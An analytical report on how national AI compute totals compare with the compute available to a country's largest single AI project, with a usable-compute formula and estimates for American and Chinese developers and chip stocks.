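# National AI compute totals and the compute of the largest single project

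## From a country's chip total to its largest project

A country's AI compute is the total computing power of the AI chips that its firms and government control. Analysts usually compare countries by this total. But each organization that builds AI systems uses only the chips it owns or rents, and a country with many chips may also have several organizations competing for them.

Suppose country A has four times as many chips as country B, but A's chips are split equally among five rival firms. If B puts four fifths of its chips under one organization, that organization has as much computing power as each of A's firms.

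The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to tell whether the result is realistic. That depends on how much of a country's compute one organization can gather, how much of that compute it can spare from serving paying customers, and how well chips from many owners work together. Here, the national stock means a country's whole supply of AI chips, measured by their total computing power. A project is one organization, or several under one command, that builds frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) with compute it can direct as a whole. Pooling means bringing compute from several organizations under one project.

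### AI chips and the unit for counting them

Training or running an AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, most of which can be done at the same time. AI chips are designed for this work and do it far faster than a laptop's general-purpose processor. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Other AI chip lines include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend.

The common unit for comparing chip totals is the H100-equivalent (H100e), because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit (low-precision) operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two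 thirds of an H100, based on the specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

H100e thus measures only a chip's specified peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, the links between chips and software, which all matter a lot. A chip running a language model often has to wait for data from memory, and faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the wait. According to Harvard Edge's tutorial *The Memory Wall*, the H100 has 3.2 times the arithmetic speed of its predecessor, the A100, but is only about 1.7 times as fast on this kind of work. The size of the memory can matter as much as its speed. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that the newer of these two Nvidia systems does up to 2.31 times as much work per dollar, although the specifications for arithmetic and memory speed implied 1.25 times at most. The extra memory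 allowed a more efficient arrangement of the model across the chips.

Slow links between chips, by contrast, can make an H100e total overstate what the chips can do. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with American export controls. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) notes that the H800 matches the H100 in peak arithmetic but has worse memory and worse connections to other chips. An H800 therefore counts as a full H100e but does less. Performance also depends on software. In SemiAnalysis's InferenceMAX benchmark, AMD's chips beat Nvidia's of the same generation on some models at some response speeds and lose at others.

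So two countries with equal totals in H100e may differ a good deal in what they can do. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, treats processing performance as a strong proxy for the capacity to both train and run models, though it uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI researchers a company could run at once. Processing performance now looks like a weaker proxy for the capacity to run models, because the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. For training, H100e remains a reasonable common unit if another step in the calculation corrects for slow links and weak memory.

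### Training, experiments, inference and takeoff

In a training run, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to produce a model by adjusting its internal numbers. Experiment compute is what researchers use to test their ideas in smaller runs before anyone commits to a large one. Inference is running a trained model, for customers or for the developer's own research.

The final training run gets most of the public attention but takes a minority of the research budget. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3%. The final runs' share of the calculations performed is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy. Even so, the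 estimates are hard to reconcile with Dean's earlier breakdown of OpenAI's compute in 2024, in which training runs took 40% of the total and research experiments 4%. Dean's training category includes more than the final runs of released models, and Dean labels the breakdown a best guess. Denain and Wu's estimates are the better guide because they are based on reported spending.

Serving customers uses much of the remaining compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and inference.

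That balance could change in a takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development and capabilities rise far faster than before. Once AI systems do most of the work of human researchers, a project can get more research labour by running more copies of its model. Better research produces a better model, which then does the next round of research faster. In Dean's forecast, a leading company does AI research at 4 times the ordinary pace in early 2027 and at 2,000 times by the end of that year. By then it uses 6% of its compute to run the AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and only 13% to serve outside customers.

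The figure of 2,000 depends on the scenario's assumption of very rapid progress, and the comparison of countries doesn't require it, but the scenario's point about the role of compute still applies. Ordinarily, a project with more chips still has to hire people to think of experiments, whereas in a takeoff the chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments. A difference in compute between the largest projects might therefore become a difference in capability within months. The size of that effect depends on what a project gains from more compute, which is a separate question.

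### Located, owned, used, available

"China's compute" or "America's compute" can mean at least four things: the chips inside the country's borders, the chips its firms own, the chips its AI developers use, or the chips a single project can use.

A country's chip total can depend on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. Epoch AI lists G42, an Emirati company, as the owner of Stargate UAE, a planned data center in the United Arab Emirates, and OpenAI as its user. It projects 250,000 H100e there by the end of 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028. Those chips would count as Emirati by location and ownership but American by use. The chips at Colossus 1, in Memphis, are American by all three measures, but SpaceXAI owns the data center and Anthropic, a competitor, uses it. Anyone measuring the largest American project therefore has to decide which company to credit with those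 chips.

Counting chips by location matters for questions of power supply, physical attack and local law, but this count has the least data. Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not record where the chips are, and its separate survey of large data centers covers a minority of the world's compute.

Ownership figures are easier to find because they rest mostly on chip makers' reported sales, but they need careful interpretation. Epoch AI's "China" category covers chips that companies in mainland China bought through official channels, and does not imply government ownership. It excludes smuggled chips, which are estimated separately, and chips that Chinese firms rent from clouds abroad. Sales totals also include chips that have not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative world sales at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. About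 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to go into service, or about 12 million if they take two.

An AI developer may use much more or much less compute than an ownership table shows. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, so the table counts it as belonging to those companies. Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the rest with the company's other products, so DeepMind has far less compute than Google's total suggests.

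Epoch AI notes that a developer may have no operational control over some of the chips that run its models, in which case it cannot move them to research. Microsoft, for example, serves OpenAI's models to its own customers on compute that may be as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet. In a comparison of largest projects, a chip should count toward a project if the developer can reassign it to different work at short notice.

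### A formula for usable compute

Usable compute is the part of a project's compute that is free for research and training and can work together efficiently. Four factors give it:

P = C × s × f × u

C is the national stock in H100e and should include only chips in operation. The project share, s, is the fraction of that stock that the project can direct. If C is 10 million and s is 0.2, the project has 2 million H100e. C and s have to describe the same set of chips. Compute that a project rents from a foreign owner is not included in C, so it has to be added separately.

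The factor f is the fraction of its compute a project has left after serving customers. OpenAI's even split in 2025 implies an f of about 0.5, which would cut the 2 million to 1 million. In Dean's scenario, outside customers take 33% of the leading company's compute in 2024 and 13% at the end of 2027, so f rises from about 0.67 to 0.87. A project can raise f by turning customers away, but a company that pays for its chips out of revenue can't do this for long. A state that pays for the chips itself can, though people who relied on the service would lose it.

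The factor u is the project's efficiency. It equals 1 when the project's chips work together as well as a single well-connected cluster of one good chip type, and it falls when the fleet mixes chips of different makes or when slow links connect its parts. In practice, no cluster gets near its peak arithmetic rate. Denain and Wu assume that companies with H800s achieve 15 to 35% of peak in the main phase of training. Losses that affect both countries equally cancel out of the comparison, so u needs to include only the losses beyond those. It must also account for differences that H100e leaves out, such as the H800's weaker memory.

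This is the least certain of the four numbers. Chips in a training run must constantly exchange partial results, and the software for that exchange usually assumes a single vendor. *HetCCL* (2026) reports that standard libraries cannot handle mixed hardware and that the libraries that can are slow. Its new library connected chips from four vendors at 17 to 19 times the bandwidth of Gloo, one of the slow libraries, and cut the time per training step by up to 16.9%, so engineers can evidently recover some of the loss. *H2* (2025) trained a model of 100 billion parameters on a little over 1,000 chips of four types. One type could take part only after some of its load was shifted to ordinary processors, which made it much less efficient. A pooled national fleet would have hundreds of thousands or millions of chips, and neither paper measures u at that scale.

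The value of u also depends on the job. Researchers can run separate experiments on separate clusters, each with its own type of chip, with little loss. The loss is greatest for a single training run across the whole fleet. If Denain and Wu are right that final runs take only a tenth to a quarter of research spending, a mixed fleet might handle the largest runs poorly but still do most of a project's research reasonably well.

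Now let country B try to equal A's largest project. The condition is that the two have the same usable compute:

C_B × s_B × f_B × u_B = C_A × s_A × f_A × u_A

Dividing both sides by everything on the left except s_B gives the break-even share, the fraction of its national stock that B must pool:

s_B = (C_A / C_B) × s_A × (f_A × u_A) / (f_B × u_B)

The first term is the ratio of national totals. The second, s_A, reduces that ratio more the more thinly A spreads its chips. The last term adjusts for how much each project can do with its chips. A result above 1 means that B cannot reach parity even by using every chip in the country.

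### Two countries in numbers

In the invented example, country A has 10 million H100e split equally among five projects, so each project has 2 million and s_A is 0.2. Country B has 2.5 million H100e in total. If f and u are the same in both countries, the last term drops out and s_B = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. B therefore matches A's largest project by pooling 80% of its stock, or 2 million H100e, in one project.

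Suppose next that B's pooled chips come from several makers and sit in distant data centers, so that u_B is 0.6 while u_A stays at 1. The break-even share becomes 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33, which means B would need a third more chips than it has. Even with its entire stock in one project, B would have 1.5 million H100e of usable compute, three quarters of what each of A's five firms has.

The factor f can undo this. For example, A's firms might use half their compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, while B's project uses only a tenth.

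| Case | Usable compute of A's largest project | Usable compute of B with every chip pooled | Share B must pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal f and u | 2.0 million | 2.5 million | 80% |
| B's u falls to 0.6 | 2.0 million | 1.5 million | 133% |
| B's u is 0.6; f is 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B | 1.0 million | 1.35 million | 74% |

In the last case B reaches parity, but this leaves about 830,000 H100e for everything else in the country. That figure includes the chips outside the pool and the tenth of the pool that still serves customers. A's five firms use 5 million H100e to serve their customers, six times as much.

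Small errors in the inputs can reverse the answer. With equal f, B can match A only if its efficiency is at least 80% of A's. If A's stock is five times B's instead of four, B has to pool all its chips and lose no efficiency. An error of that size is quite possible, since a single assumption about installation delays moves the estimate of the world's working chips from 16 million to 12 million. A's share can also change. If two of its five firms merge, B would need 160% of its stock to match A, so the rival's response matters a great deal.

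The formula also treats the factors as independent, which they are unlikely to be. A state pooling its chips would presumably begin with the newest and best-connected clusters. Going from 50% to 80% of the stock means adding older chips, smaller sites and hardware from other makers, so u falls as s rises. It also means taking over firms with customers, so either f falls or those customers lose service. The last few percent of a national stock would add much less usable compute than the first few.

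### Where the total matters and where the largest project does

For many purposes, the national total is the right figure to compare. An economy's demand for AI consists of millions of separate requests, and a bank and a hospital can use different companies' chips at the same time without coordinating. Much military use is similar. A government that wants AI for logistics, translation and image analysis can buy from several suppliers, and the national stock limits what they can provide. If it wants the single most capable model for planning or cyber operations, the size of the largest project matters too. The total also affects how well a country absorbs losses. When a data center burns down or an attacker disables it, the owner can move the work to chips elsewhere, and a country with 10 million H100e has more chips available for this than a country with 2.5 million. The supply of new chips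 also matters. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a country with good access to new chips could replace even a heavy loss fairly soon.

The largest project's compute matters most clearly for a frontier training run, because all the chips in the run work on one model and a rival firm's chips in the same country contribute nothing to it. Large single sites make such runs easier. According to Epoch AI, the compute of the largest AI data center doubled every seven months from August 2024 and was about 760,000 H100e in late May 2026. Each 2-million-H100e project in the example would have to spread over several sites of that size, whichever country it was in.

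It is less clear which number to use for a lead in research. Experiments are easy to divide among firms, so in principle A's five firms could explore five times as many ideas as any one of them. But competitors keep results to themselves and repeat one another's work, which is a reason to compare single projects. Results also spread, though, through publications, staff who change jobs, imitation and theft. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier should be able to skip much of the costly exploration, because it can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax, with its larger share of spending on final runs, fits that idea, but Z.ai does not, so the evidence is thin. If results passed freely among A's firms but seldom reached B, A's leading project would benefit from experiments run on all 10 million of A's H100e, and a project in B with the same 2 million would still fall behind.

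## How American AI compute is divided among firms

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American companies often called hyperscalers for the size of their data center fleets, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But no hyperscaler devotes all its chips to one AI project, and OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several owners at once, so these figures are only a starting point for estimating the project share, s.

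### The owners

Google has the most compute, about 5 million H100e. Its own TPUs make up roughly 3.7 million of that, and Epoch AI attributes the company's lead to them. Meta owns more Nvidia chips than Google, about 1.8 million H100e against 1.2 million. AMD chips bring Meta's total to 2.3 million, around a tenth of the world's compute.

Hyperscalers use their chips in three main ways: renting them to AI developers and other customers, supplying their own AI laboratories, and running AI inside existing products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI says it is unclear which of these uses the most compute.

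These figures give a rough estimate of the total American stock. If the hyperscalers' 71% share also applies to the 12 to 16 million H100e running worldwide at the end of 2025, the hyperscalers had between 8.5 and 11.4 million. SpaceX's Colossus data centers in Memphis add about 0.55 million, for a total of 9 to 12 million. The true figure is probably higher, because this count leaves out CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, and other smaller American owners.

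### The users

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five American developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. It believes these five had the most compute of any AI developers. Two of them, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, are divisions of hyperscalers. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to SpaceX and gets most of its compute from Colossus.

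| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The evidence behind these numbers varies a lot in quality. OpenAI's is among the best because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Estimating computing power from electrical power requires knowing which chips are in use. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so a gigawatt runs about 690,000 of them. Nvidia's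 newer GB200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts per chip but counts as 2.5 H100s, so a gigawatt supports 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI doesn't know OpenAI's exact mix of chips, so it assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on estimates of its compute. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which at rental prices at the time implies 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 and power implies 384,000. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that OpenAI's power figures include cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI has fewer chips than the median estimate.

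The estimate for Anthropic relies on a less reliable source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Both numbers could be right if much of Anthropic's growth came late in the year, or if it pays less for compute because it uses many Amazon and Google chips. The known data centers make a total above a million H100e plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. Another Amazon site in Mississippi probably adds 200,000, and Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs.

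SpaceXAI's compute is easier to estimate because most of it is in two data centers whose chip counts SpaceX has largely disclosed. Epoch AI's documentation gives a median of 635,000 H100e and its announcement gives 615,000, but the difference hardly affects the comparison.

### How Google and Meta divide their fleets

The estimates for DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the weakest. The size of each parent company's fleet is known fairly well, but the fraction that goes to frontier AI is largely guesswork.

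Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind accounts for 46% of Google's running fleet, or 1.58 million H100e, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%. The estimate starts with Google's 5 million H100e and assumes that 69% of them were running, which leaves 3.4 million. About half of those serve Google Cloud, where some run DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half.

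Indirect evidence suggests that DeepMind's share of Google's compute is large. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent about $16.8 billion in 2025 in a category that is mostly shared AI research and development. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, including about $8 billion on compute, and Google probably gets more compute for its money because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone used roughly 40% of Google's compute. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the even split between cloud and everything else, because training and serving Gemini to consumers could together leave almost nothing for Google's other internal uses.

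The share of Meta's compute that goes to its AI laboratory is uncertain because Meta also runs recommender systems, the AI models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. These support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, and Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Later that year it began hiring aggressively for the laboratory and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI's median estimate is that the laboratory gets 52% of Meta's running chips. Its range is 33% to 81%, a choice it describes as "vibe-sy", and it adds a small amount of rented compute to the laboratory's total.

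A parent company can also change this division by reassigning chips it already has. If Google gave DeepMind the whole non-cloud half of its fleet, and DeepMind kept its estimated share of the cloud half, DeepMind would have about 2.3 million H100e, a third more than OpenAI's median. Google would not have to take chips from outside cloud customers, but it would have to shut down the recommender systems and other AI behind much of its existing business. A full transfer is therefore unlikely, but a partial one would be much easier than a merger between rivals.

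### How concentrated the five projects are

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, of which OpenAI has 28%. A common way to summarise such a division is to square each developer's share and add the squares, which gives more weight to large shares. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal-sized projects that would be just as concentrated:

1 / (0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100²) ≈ 4.5

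American frontier compute was close to evenly divided among five developers. Merging all five would have created a project with 3.5 times OpenAI's compute.

The result is fairly robust to changes in the inputs. If DeepMind had 2.5 million H100e, the top of its interval, it would replace OpenAI as the largest project, and the division would be equivalent to 4.1 equal projects. A merger would then multiply the largest project's compute by 2.8. Epoch AI's rougher estimates for the end of 2024 give 4.6 equal projects, so there is little sign that compute became more concentrated among the five during 2025, even though their combined compute roughly quadrupled.

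This calculation covers only the five developers. The share s is based on the whole national stock, of which the largest American project has a smaller share. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e was about 15 to 19% of the 9 to 12 million running under American ownership. The invented country A, with five equal firms and no compute outside them, had an s of 20%, so by this measure American compute was slightly more divided than country A's.

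### The compute outside the frontier projects

OpenAI used between 11 and 15% of the AI compute running worldwide. The five developers together used about 38% if chips take one quarter to go into service. If chips take two quarters, the world total falls to 12 million, the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory also fall, and the five developers' share is roughly 47%. Both shares fit Epoch AI's earlier judgement that the five probably had less than half of the world's compute.

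The companies behind the AI boom use a minority of the chips, partly because the transformer, the type of neural network underlying chatbots, also works well for many other purposes. Companies now use it in image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems, and some of these uses earn a lot of money. Meta has no obvious reason to move chips from a profitable advertising system as long as each additional chip there still pays for itself. Cloud companies rent chips to whoever will pay, including smaller developers of language models and firms that run models whose weights anyone can download.

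Chinese companies hold another part of the remainder. Microsoft and Amazon also have laboratories that train large models, but Epoch AI says it knows little about the size of their frontier efforts. Their known models are less advanced than DeepMind's, so the two companies presumably use less compute for them, but a sixth or seventh large American project would make the division slightly more even than the figure of 4.5 indicates.

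The United States could draw on the chips outside its frontier projects as a reserve in an emergency. Merging the five leading developers would create a project with 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, and adding every other running American chip would raise that to at least five to seven times. The additional chips would be harder to use than the first 6 million, because many of them serve the customers of thousands of other businesses, and some are presumably older or scattered over small sites. Still, a rival country that compares itself only with the five developers would underestimate the compute the United States could gather.

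The frontier developers' share could also change from its 2025 level. OpenAI's compute quadrupled that year while the world's tripled. How far firms can keep increasing their share by renting and buying compute depends on the market for it.

### What remains after serving customers

OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and inference in 2025, so it had about 900,000 H100e for research and training at the end of the year. Research took a larger share in 2024.

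Anthropic has since published more detailed accounts in its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, or 27%. Free access to Anthropic's model, Claude, took at most another $640 million, according to a calculation in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That left at least 66% for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

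The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives at least 51%, so f, the fraction left after serving customers, rose while revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar of compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This weakens the idea that a commercial project must choose between its customers and its research. If each chip that serves customers earns enough, it can pay for two others that do research. There was still some trade-off, because Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had. It also says all its work shares a single pool of compute, so presumably it could have moved more chips from research to customers and chose not to.

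Differences in f, the share of compute used for research and training, can change the ranking of projects. Applying 51% and 66% to Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 gives 610,000 to 790,000 for research and training, so Anthropic might have trailed OpenAI by as little as a tenth, compared with a third in total compute. However, these percentages are shares of spending, and the chips may be divided differently. Alphabet's research spending is weak evidence that DeepMind has around a million H100e for research and development, which would put it slightly ahead of OpenAI. It is therefore uncertain which American research project is the largest, but its size is less uncertain, at around 0.9 to 1 million H100e.

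A foreign project that served no customers would have needed about a million H100e at the end of 2025 to match the largest American project, plus more to offset any losses from mixed chips and slow links. That requirement has risen quickly since. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone and that its compute spending is growing 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI had not updated its estimates for the five developers, but OpenAI's spending plan implies that the company's compute will more than triple over the year, since newer chips do more work per dollar. If OpenAI still devotes half of its compute to research, the largest American project will have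 about 3 million H100e for research and training by the end of 2026.

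## How Chinese AI compute is divided

Estimates of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 range from about 1 million H100e to about 5 million, mainly because analysts count different chips. The lowest figure covers only chips that companies in mainland China bought through official channels. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts these at just over 5% of the world's compute, less than any of the top American hyperscalers owns. Higher estimates add smuggled chips, and the highest also add compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

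### Estimates of the national stock

The most complete count, *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk newsletter, April 2026), adds up four sources of compute.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
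| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

China's total, including rented chips, is about a seventh of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But the rented chips belong to someone else, often an American company, so the American stock already includes many of them. Without the rented chips, China has 1.8 million H100e by this count, or 9% of the world's compute.

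In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, starting from the work that Chinese AI systems do. He estimated that this work requires at least 558,000 H100e and assumed that only 20% of all the chips China can use are busy at any moment. Assuming 10% instead would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million. The two authors didn't share their numbers beforehand, but their agreement is still weak evidence because the result depends so much on one assumed percentage.

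Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press reports allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100e. How much of the smuggling has come to light is unknown, but Epoch AI's median assumption is about a quarter, with a range of 10% to 80%. A separate estimate multiplies the number of grey-market sellers inside China by the volume each one handles. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer and more powerful B200s.

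Epoch AI's estimate is probably better, since it starts from a list of individual cases. Adding it to ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips gives about 2 million H100e inside China, a tenth of the world's compute.

Official Chinese totals are in exaflops. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), an article in the Russian trade press, gives the industry ministry's total as 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026. The conversion to H100e depends on the precision of the operations. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second but only half as many at 16 bits, so the total would be 1.1 million H100e if counted at 8 bits and 2.2 million at 16 bits. If some of the total counts 4-bit operations, which newer chips perform faster still, the number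 of H100e is smaller. An official total can also include older chips that Epoch AI leaves out, and it presumably misses many smuggled ones.

Even Chinese sources differ on the country's computing power. The market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur project 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. China's planning commission already counted more than 2,450 exaflops at the end of July, so the two sources probably use different definitions.

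China's compute has grown during 2026. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented compute is nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts rented compute at 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These figures imply that Chinese developers had access to somewhat more than 4 million H100e in autumn 2026.

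### Nvidia chips and Chinese chips

A little over half of the 2 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025 came from foreign makers, almost all of it from Nvidia. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, but these count as only 224,000 H100e. Nvidia limited the H20's arithmetic speed to comply with American export rules but gave it fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. Measuring in H100e therefore understates China's capacity to serve users.

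Huawei made more than three quarters of the Chinese part, about 700,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are less powerful and add up to only 70,500 H100e. Baidu's Kunlunxin sold about 200,000 chips, or 25,800 H100e.

Huawei's output is still rising. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, report sales of 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, compared with 650,000 in ChinaTalk's count. They rate each chip at about 0.76 H100e, based on Huawei's own disclosures, but it is unclear how closely the chips match their specifications in practice.

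Nvidia's H200 could have changed the mix quickly. The United States approved licences to export it to China, but Epoch AI found that shipments had not begun by the end of January 2026. Hindustan Times reports that Beijing has since in effect blocked the imports to make companies use domestic chips. A large number of H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in if the shortage gets worse.

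### Who holds the chips

No one has published a project-level estimate comparable to Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI and its American rivals for any Chinese developer. Epoch AI treats mainland buyers as one group and leaves the breakdown for later work. ChinaTalk's count sorts chips by where they came from, so it doesn't show who has them now.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, probably has the most AI compute in China, and the best evidence is its spending. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reports that the company considered spending up to $70 billion on data centers and other infrastructure in 2026, more than double the previous year. GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* puts an earlier plan at about $30 billion and, citing the *South China Morning Post*, gives a total of around $105 billion for Chinese cloud providers.

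Alibaba and Tencent also appear to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Hindustan Times reports that they and ByteDance are first in line for the best Chinese chips. Kunlunxin's sales are a weak guide to Baidu's compute because they do not show how many chips Baidu kept for itself.

Huawei both sells chips and runs data centers. Cottier and Bye estimate from chip sales and satellite images of cooling equipment that its campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e in operation. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. The campus probably serves many users, so Huawei's own AI developers may have much less compute than the campus total.

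DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, an investment firm that had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Those chips amounted to only about 3,000 H100e. DeepSeek later disclosed that training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 2,000 chips running for two months, but this doesn't put an upper limit on how many chips it has. Even less information is available about the compute of Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models.

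Some chips belong to companies that don't build frontier AI. Epoch AI describes a broker who arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a maker of electrical appliances. Other buyers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A national project that wanted these chips would first have to find them, and their owners have some reason not to disclose how they got them.

### Scattered public data centers

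State telecom operators and local governments own another part of China's AI compute, which is spread over many sites and often underused. Their share is unknown. This compute seems the easiest for a national project to take, because the state already controls it and using idle chips would not displace customers. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reports that the government has also drafted a plan for a national network of data centers, with 80% Chinese chips, at a cost of $295 billion.

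It is much easier to establish that some compute is idle than to establish how much. Corvino's 20% would mean more than 2 million H100e are idle at any moment, but he chose that number based on conversations and other people's estimates. It includes chips in transit, clusters being set up, training hardware between runs and reserves for later demand. ChinaTalk gives no separate figure for public data centers.

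Low use might also mean that a site's chips are too few or too poorly connected for large training runs. Such sites could still run separate experiments or serve users, which would free better clusters for training. But counting their full H100e toward a pooled project would probably overstate what the project gained.

### Compute rented abroad

Chinese firms rent some of their best chips abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle provides for ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in the region. Cloud companies publish little about their Chinese customers, so *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* can only put the rented compute between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound is far above any estimate of China's total and mostly reflects how limited the data are.

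Chinese companies can use this compute for large-scale training, and evidently do, by sending their data and code to one foreign site and training the model entirely there. This avoids the delay in sending data over long distances, which ChinaTalk's April estimate suggested would probably rule out such training. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* now estimates that rented clusters are about a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories could only have rented the chips or used smuggled ones.

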